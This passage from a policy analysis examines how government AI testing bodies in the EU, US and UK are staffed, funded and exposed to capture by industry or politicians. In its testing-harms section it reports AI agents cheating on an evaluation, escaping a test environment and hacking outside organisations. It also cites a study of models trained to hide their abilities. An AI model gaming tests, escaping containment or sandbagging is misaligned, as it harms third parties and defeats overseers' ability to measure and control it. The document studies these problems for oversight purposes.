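The AI Office has the strongest legal right to see models, while CAISI and UK AISI still depend on voluntary agreements. Since August 2026, companies have had to answer the AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the attack on Hugging Face fell into a grey area, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). To learn what happens inside companies, the Commission can interview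 their staff during investigations, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

CAISI's obstacles to using secret information are mostly within the government. Khan notes that its staff would need clearances, and that agencies outside the Commerce Department have no established way to feed classified data into its evaluations. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, so a specialist who joined for a one-year tour could spend half of it waiting to be cleared.

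### Staff, budgets and pay

Counts of the AI Office's safety unit differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, told a member of the European Parliament in a reply reported in June 2026 that the unit had over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36 in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit.

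The Commission expects to add about 40 people to these two units during 2027, if the budget allows. That would be an increase of 56%, but some of the new staff would be lawyers, paralegals and administrators. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

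The European Commission requires applicants to be EU citizens and speak a second EU language, which excludes most British and American specialists, including those who already test models at UK AISI. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. It has still recruited some well-regarded researchers, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

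Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for technical staff, converted to dollars:

| Employer | Base pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

The company figures come from salary websites and leave out shares, which can be worth a lot. EU staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, so the gap in take-home pay is probably smaller than the table shows. Still, the AI Office pays much less than another public body that does similar work.

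In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the amount was the same in the two previous years. Representative Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, though he expects the real need to be closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million to do its work under the administration's AI Action Plan.

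CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The administration had pushed out his predecessor, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. But people who have worked at a leading company are among the few with the right experience for the job.

UK AISI has an estimated six to eight times CAISI's funding, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. UK AISI shows that a government can build a capable testing body within a few years when it pays well and recruits internationally, but UK AISI has never had to finish a test by a legal deadline.

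### How capacity decides legal force

Khan's critique, which the Institute for Security and Technology published on 18 June 2026, goes through OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework* clause by clause. OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block their release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI didn't finish in time because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

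The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan describes this as the reverse of the usual precaution, since the model is released because the regulator is overloaded. The American AI Security Act has a similar default and the same problem. OpenAI's proposal also delays the whole duty until CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". If Congress passed the law but kept CAISI's budget at $10 million, the duty might never begin.

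Even an evaluator with enough capacity for the year can miss deadlines if several models arrive at once. Suppose it can run two 30-day reviews at a time, or about 24 a year, and companies submit 20 models. Rival companies often release models within days of each other, and if four arrive in the same week, two will still be waiting for review when their 30 days run out. An agency that had to meet every deadline would need spare staff who had little to do in quiet months.

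An overworked agency could also meet its deadlines by testing less. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 attempts on average. An evaluator who makes 60 attempts has about a 5% chance of never seeing it succeed, but one who makes 10 has about a 60% chance. Both could file a report on time, and the two reviews would count equally under the law.

Drug regulation provides some evidence that deadlines affect the quality of an agency's decisions. After 1992 the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. A company can't sell a new drug just because the FDA has missed its date, so the agency can take longer when it has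 to.

Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of models it must evaluate, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension helps with a temporary rush but not a permanent shortage. Whichever default Congress chose, it could wait to start the review period until the developer had supplied a working model and answered the evaluator's first questions, so that the developer couldn't use up the period by responding slowly.

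### When testing causes harm

A test of hacking ability can lead to real hacking. On 31 July 2026, AP reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Anadolu Agency also reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month. According to Stan, they were trying to cheat on their own evaluation and got out of a secure test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. Government testers face the same hazard. In 122 of UK AISI's test runs, models had access to the internet, where their mistakes can affect other people's computers.

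These cases suggest that a tester needs to be good at containment as well as measurement. Before a test starts, staff must check that the environment is actually cut off, not just that the settings say it is. Someone must also watch the model while it works and be able to stop it at once. In Anthropic's case, about three months passed between the first faulty evaluation and the public disclosure, which suggests that nobody was watching closely enough. The OpenAI case shows that even a correctly configured environment can fail if the model finds a flaw the testers don't know about.

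An agency would often run models in a more dangerous form than the public uses, with safeguards off, the best available tools and a large budget for each attempt. A unit of 40 people would have to assign several security engineers to contain the models before it measured anything. It could avoid some of this work by testing on the developer's computers, but then it would depend on the developer's containment, and the developer could see how the test worked. A statute should settle who pays if a government test damages somebody's systems, because an agency that feared lawsuits might choose tests that were safe but too easy.

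### Ways to close the gap

**Hiring and pay.** OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI hiring powers like those Congress created for the CHIPS semiconductor programme. Khan replies that these powers would speed up hiring but not close the pay gap. The general federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, which is where METR's salary range begins. Congress could exempt CAISI from that scale, as it has done for financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Obernolte that he wants talented people to come for tours of duty. They would bring current knowledge, but on short tours they would leave soon after learning how the agency works. IFP wants Congress to create a foundation that would help fund a supply of recruits for NIST, although donations from AI companies would need strict limits.

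**Fees on developers.** If five companies shared a budget of $100 million, each would pay $20 million a year. The largest developers under the FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $10 billion over three years, so the fee would be at most 0.6% of their average annual spending. If developers paid a fee for each new model, the revenue would also grow with the work, which answers Khan's point about matching money to the number of evaluations. The FDA has used fees to hire many more reviewers, but it negotiates its performance goals with the industry each time Congress renews the fees. Congress could avoid that danger by writing the fees for AI developers into the statute.

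**National laboratories.** The US Energy Department's laboratories already have supercomputers, cleared staff and experts on nuclear and biological weapons. Contractors run most of them, so their scientists are not on the federal pay scale. Using the laboratories is probably the quickest way to get classified tests of weapons knowledge. They have less experience with manipulation or with AI that does research by itself, and testing would compete with their other work.

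Governments could share the work of testing, with one building biology tests and another cyber tests. UK AISI already publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, so other testers don't have to write their own. But governments are unlikely to share tests that depend on secret intelligence, and each would still have to choose its own limits. A flaw in a shared test would also affect every country that used it.

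**Contracted evaluators.** The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Contractors are useful for rare skills that an agency needs only a few weeks a year. However, Lawfare describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Khan questions whether the United States needs a private system. The federal programme that approves cloud services for government use relies on private assessors because it has too many products for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the work itself and might be ready sooner.

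Pay and fees deserve priority, because the other remedies still require the agency to have specialists of its own. Without them, it could not judge a contractor's test or know what to ask of a national laboratory.

### Whether companies will always know more

A company's staff train a model, study it for months before outsiders see it, and use it every day in their own research, so they know which tools and instructions get the best results from it. Sceptics of government testing argue that no budget will give an agency the same knowledge, because the company can always pay more for the best people and the next model will be different.

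The usual reply is that a regulator needs to check tests but doesn't have to invent them all. Companies run most of the trials behind new drugs, and FDA staff examine the raw data, repeat the analysis and inspect some of the trial sites. An AI agency could similarly rerun some of a company's tests. Suppose a company reports 200 test results and 20 of them are wrong. An agency that reruns 20 of those tests, chosen at random, has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error, which would justify a closer look at the rest.

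An agency that reruns a company's test can catch careless or dishonest work, but not a flaw in the test's design. In the virology example, an agency that repeated the written test would get the same score of 95 as the company and still not know whether novices could use the model's help. An agency that updates tests has to judge their design, which takes more knowledge than auditing does.

An agency does have one advantage over every company, since it can see the work of all of them. If one developer shares a better way to bring out a model's abilities, the agency can try it on a rival's model, even if the rival doesn't know the method exists. The agency would have to protect the first company's trade secrets, but it could build a fuller picture of what models can do than any single developer has.

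The kind of access matters as much as the number of staff. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by researchers at UK AISI and other organisations, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training did bring out the hidden abilities. An agency that can only send a model questions would therefore be easy to fool, and would have a much better chance of finding hidden abilities if it had the legal right to retrain a copy.

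Khan warns that a neutral statute would in effect become an industry regime if companies wrote the benchmarks behind it. Khan would accept industry's technical advice if the government published the methods, had outsiders validate them and kept the final say over what the tests measure. Officials can meet those conditions only if some of them understand the methods well enough to reject one.

### What would settle the point

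A blind trial could measure how much companies' extra knowledge helps them test models. Independent researchers would prepare ten models and hide a harmless but difficult skill in five of them. A company team, an agency team and a contractor would each have 30 days to find the five. If the agency found nearly as many as the company, the sceptics' argument would be much weaker. Repeating the trial with different levels of access would show which legal rights an agency needs most.

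Testing bodies could also publish how many evaluations they began, how many they finished on time and how many attempts each one included. In the United States, this may require a policy change. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) cited reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings.

The AI Office's recruitment in 2027 will provide further evidence. If the office fills its 40 posts and its evaluations then find dangers that developers had missed, a lack of money and staff was probably the main obstacle. If it can't fill the posts on its present terms, the Commission will have to change its pay and citizenship rules. If it fills them and still finds only what companies have already reported, that would support the sceptics.

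## Whether the companies or the government of the day would capture the agency

An agency that gets its models, its methods and many of its staff from the companies it regulates may come to see the risks as those companies do. It will also answer to politicians, who may want a test to be easier for one company or harder for another. "Capture" usually refers only to influence by industry, but political influence could do just as much harm.

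### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that critics often accuse agencies of capture on thin evidence. They want a critic to define the public interest in terms that others can challenge, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it. Evidence that a company had a motive or gained from the change is not enough.

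Suppose an agency replaces the laboratory tasks in its virology trial. A model that raised novices' success rate by 12 percentage points on the old tasks raises it by only 8 on the new ones, so it falls below the limit of 10 and passes. This would meet the standard for capture only if the new tasks measured the danger less well than the old ones and the company had pressed for them in order to pass. If the old tasks were faulty, the company has gained from a better test.

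Many scholars mistakenly explained a 1927 decision by the Federal Radio Commission not to open more frequencies as a favour to existing broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that on closer examination there is essentially no evidence of this, and that listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision.

The standard for accusing an agency of capture will miss some real cases, because companies seldom leave proof of what they intended. Carpenter and Moss accept this limit of their standard because they think false accusations are more common. But a legislature can reasonably take precautions against capture on weaker evidence than an accusation requires.

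Capture is also a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system, and "weak" if industry influence only reduces the benefit of regulation. They suspect strong capture is rare. An AI agency with somewhat lenient tests might still stop the most dangerous models, so proof of some influence would be a reason to reform the agency, but not necessarily to abolish it.

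### How companies could bend a test

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Frontier AI meets all three. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared such arguments to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

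Frequent updates would give companies many chances to make such arguments with little public attention. Suppose the limit is 10 points and a model raises novices' success rate by 13 points. Over two years, the agency accepts ten technical changes that developers suggest, such as a shorter time limit or a stricter definition of success, and each lowers the measured increase by 3%. No single change lowers it by more than 0.4 points, but together they reduce it to 9.6, and the model passes. A proposal to raise the limit to 13 would probably have made the news, but few journalists would have covered any of the ten changes.

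Officials may also favour the industry without any pressure from it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb an industry's assumptions and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. An engineer who joins the agency after five years at an AI company may regard that company's way of testing as the obvious one. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if companies had set out to shape officials' thinking for their own benefit and the public had suffered.

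Large companies could instead push for tests that only they can afford. If an agency demanded a $4 million trial with 2,000 participants for each of five models a year, a developer that spends $100 million a year on training would have to spend another $20 million. The cost would matter little to the largest developers. Such behavior was the main worry in early theories of capture, but the use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. One economist thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run can cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees were more worried that companies would get weak rules or none.

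### The evidence of company influence

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees named the main ways in which they thought companies influenced policy:

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
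|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, including which risks and measures people discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small, and the results are experts' impressions from a time when the United States had almost no rules for companies to capture. They are useful for deciding where to look for influence, but they can't show that a company changed a particular decision.

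Lobbying records show how much access companies have. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees said that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI that year were with industry. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies the industry favours.

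People also move between the companies and the bodies that test their models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Collin Burns moved from Anthropic to CAISI in 2026 but stayed only briefly. No public evidence shows that Kelly or Sunak favoured either company while in office.

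Birhane and colleagues looked for 27 methods of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The results depended heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles chosen because they dealt with capture, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a broader search. They also found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of these an official held a stake in a company while in office. They did not test whether any of this changed a regulation.

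The EU's Code of Practice is the closest example of companies helping to write testing rules. The Commission gave model developers special access by inviting them to separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis which found that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. If that analysis is right, the text moved in a direction that many of the companies wanted. But the drafters may have weakened it for another reason, such as the lack of reliable tests for harm to human rights. The final Code still requires developers to assess four severe risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and Meta refused to sign it. The evidence justifies suspicion of capture but does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing it.

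Public comments provide some evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study can't show what companies tell officials in private, where they may share their most persuasive data. In other industries, some earlier studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, while others found only a weak link between commenters' requests and agencies' decisions.

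The access and spending are well documented, but none of these studies traces a change in a binding AI test to company pressure. Few binding tests exist, so the lack of such a finding is weak evidence that companies would not pressure an agency.

### Pressure from the government of the day

An administration could help a favoured company without changing the published limit. Suppose a model may raise novices' success rate by no more than 10 points. Company A's model raises it by 9 points with a standard harness and 14 with the strongest one available. Company B's raises it by 7 and 11. An official who tested A's model with the standard harness and B's with the strongest would pass A and block B, although B's model helps novices less than A's with either harness.

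Governments can also have legitimate reasons to change a limit. If the statute allows it, a president who promised voters looser rules may raise the limit for every company, and voters can judge the result. Officials abuse this power when they choose a test because of whom it will help or hurt, or when they present a political choice as a technical revision.

Political appointees affect how agencies enforce safety rules. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of the US mine safety regulator in which appointees measurably changed its actions, beyond the industry's influence. The regulator also became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. An AI agency that had prevented every disaster would have less public attention to protect it from capture.

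Rules can also change from one administration to the next. Mehta points to the US council that decides which financial firms need extra supervision. It tightened its procedure in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change. If AI developers expected similar reversals, they might put off an expensive safeguard until after an election.

ARI reports that in June 2026, when officials restricted Anthropic's models, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. This makes it somewhat less likely that officials singled out Anthropic, although a request is much milder than a sudden demand for a licence. Outsiders can't tell whether officials treated the two companies alike, because nobody has published the criteria.

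Companies and politicians can also work together. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, became a standard example of an agency captured by the industry it regulated. Moss and Carpenter cite research finding that voters and elected legislators had also pushed it to favour the industry. An AI company could similarly bypass the agency's scientists and appeal to the White House, as technology figures reportedly did before Trump postponed his order in May 2026. Rules on contact between companies and agency staff would not have covered those appeals.

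Job security offers little protection against political interference now that the President can remove most regulators at will. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would also appoint the Under Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Safeguards would therefore have to make interference visible and give courts a reason to reverse it.

### Whether statutes and private verifiers are less exposed

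Companies can lobby a legislature as well as an agency, and legislators, unlike agency scientists, need campaign money. Carpenter and Moss point out that once an industry has tilted a statute in its favour, an agency will find it very hard to serve the public under it. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU AI Act by raising its compute thresholds and widening its exemption for open-source models. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the AI company Mistral, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

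However, legislators vote in public. A detailed statute gives companies fewer chances to push for changes, although any change they win will last longer. It also gives more protection against a president, who can't rewrite it alone but can appoint officials who enforce it weakly.

Private verifiers depend on developers for their fees and on the government for their licences, so either could put pressure on them. Their main advantage is that two independent organisations can test each model, so a company or minister who wants a lenient result would have to persuade both.

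Dean Ball, who favours private verifiers, raises another objection to a central agency. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, universities, healthcare companies and the media, all of which might press a regulator to hold it back. This is a real danger for an agency with a broad duty to make AI "safe", but a much smaller one for an agency that can act only on mass-casualty weapons and similar risks. Lawyers, for example, would have little reason to lobby over a test of whether an AI model helps people make dangerous viruses.

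### Testing the safeguards

ARI's blueprint includes several financial protections for private verifiers, including a fund run by the regulator that would collect fees from developers and pay the verifiers. Developers would still have influence, because a verifier would lose income if a developer chose someone else. The fund would work better in the last phase of ARI's plan, when the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. The fund would also give the government some power over verifiers, so a statute should set the fees by formula and require prompt payment.

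ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. If the industry had five developers paying equal fees, a verifier with no other income would need at least four of them as clients to meet a 25% cap. Each verifier would then test nearly the whole industry, so a flaw in its method would affect almost every company. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. This avoids the problem, but it makes the cap weakest when verifiers have the fewest clients and most need protection.

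Under ARI's protections, government examiners and private verifiers would both rotate periodically, so that nobody spent a whole career with one developer. A regulator could replace a third of each team every year, which would bring in new people without losing everyone who understood the developer's systems.

The other protection is to restrict people from moving between the agency and the companies it examines. A strict version could leave the agency without specialists. Suppose half of a 40-person unit once worked for the five main developers, four people from each. A ban on hiring from developers would exclude all 20, while a rule against working on a former employer's models would remove only four from any one test. The agency could also make recruits sell their shares, which would deal with the kind of conflict that Birhane and colleagues found in four of their ten cases. Limits on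 jobs after leaving are harder to set. A two-year ban would discourage officials from pleasing a future employer, but it would also discourage good candidates from joining.

The easiest way for the agency to guard against capture by either companies or politicians is to publish its reasons for each change. It could say who suggested the change, what evidence supported it, and how many existing models would move from failing to passing. In the example of the ten small changes, it could also report the total effect of all changes since the limit was set. Kwak suggests appointing "devil's advocates" within agencies, and one of them could argue against each proposed change before it took effect. If a test is secret, the agency could give the full record to congressional staff with security clearances.

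But officials can give reasons without listening to anyone. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author concluded that agencies often cite comments to strengthen their position in court. Mehta borrows a stronger requirement from bank regulation, where a public index indicates when to tighten controls, and officials may depart from it but must address it publicly. An AI agency could use such an index to expose political decisions, though companies would then have a reason to influence how it was calculated.

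An outside scientific panel can spot a weak argument that a judge or journalist would miss. Its members may have conflicts of interest too, since many academics depend on AI companies for grants and computing power. Politicians can also remove members. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a group of specialists advising it on fine particles, and in 2021, under a new president, it dismissed every member of its main outside committee on air quality. Fixed, staggered terms would make removal harder, as would letting the National Academies, which advise the government on science, nominate some members.

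Federal judges, who have life tenure, can reject a change that lacks good evidence. Moss and Carpenter note that this works only after the agency has acted and someone with the right to sue does so. Court review is therefore much better at correcting strict tests than lenient ones. A company that an administration had treated unfairly would sue at once, but an ordinary citizen would struggle to show a personal injury from a biology test that was slightly too easy. Congress could partly fill this gap by having the Government Accountability Office review every decision that lets more models pass. The office's yearly report under the FRONTIER Act would cover verifiers' independence from the industry, but not the Under Secretary's.

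The safeguards would slow an agency by very different amounts:

| Safeguard | Likely delay to a new test |
|---|---|
| Pooled fees and revenue caps | None once they are in place |
| Rotation | Little if a few people change at a time, months if a whole team does |
| Limits on staff movement | None directly, but strict limits make hiring slower |
| Published reasons | Days or weeks |
| Outside panel | Weeks with a deadline, months without one |
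| Public comments before the change | Months |
| Public comments after the change | None for the first version |
| Court review | None if the test stays in force, months or years if a court suspends it |

A statute could require the agency to take comments before changing the capability limit, which should be rare. For a new test under the same limit, the agency could publish its reasons, consult the panel within a fixed number of weeks and take comments afterwards.

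### What would settle the point

A record of every revision could show whether companies were influencing the tests in their favor. Independent scientists would run the old and new versions on the same models and judge which measured the danger better, without knowing who had proposed the change. If developers and agency staff had each proposed 15 revisions, and 12 of the developers' weakened the test compared with 7 of the staff's, investigators would have a reason to examine correspondence and meetings. The difference would not be proof, because a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight.

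According to an article in ProMarket, a widely accepted index of capture might make officials more alert to industry influence, but there are not yet agreed measures or enough qualified people to apply them without bias. An AI agency could at least keep relevant records from its first test onward, while few companies and revisions are involved.

Political interference would leave different evidence. If the government published the criteria behind its June 2026 requests to Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders could check whether it had applied them equally. If an agency changed its limits for every company soon after a change of president in January 2029, and published its reasons, that would look like a change of policy. If results improved mainly for the new president's allies while the evidence about their models stayed the same, that would look much more like capture.
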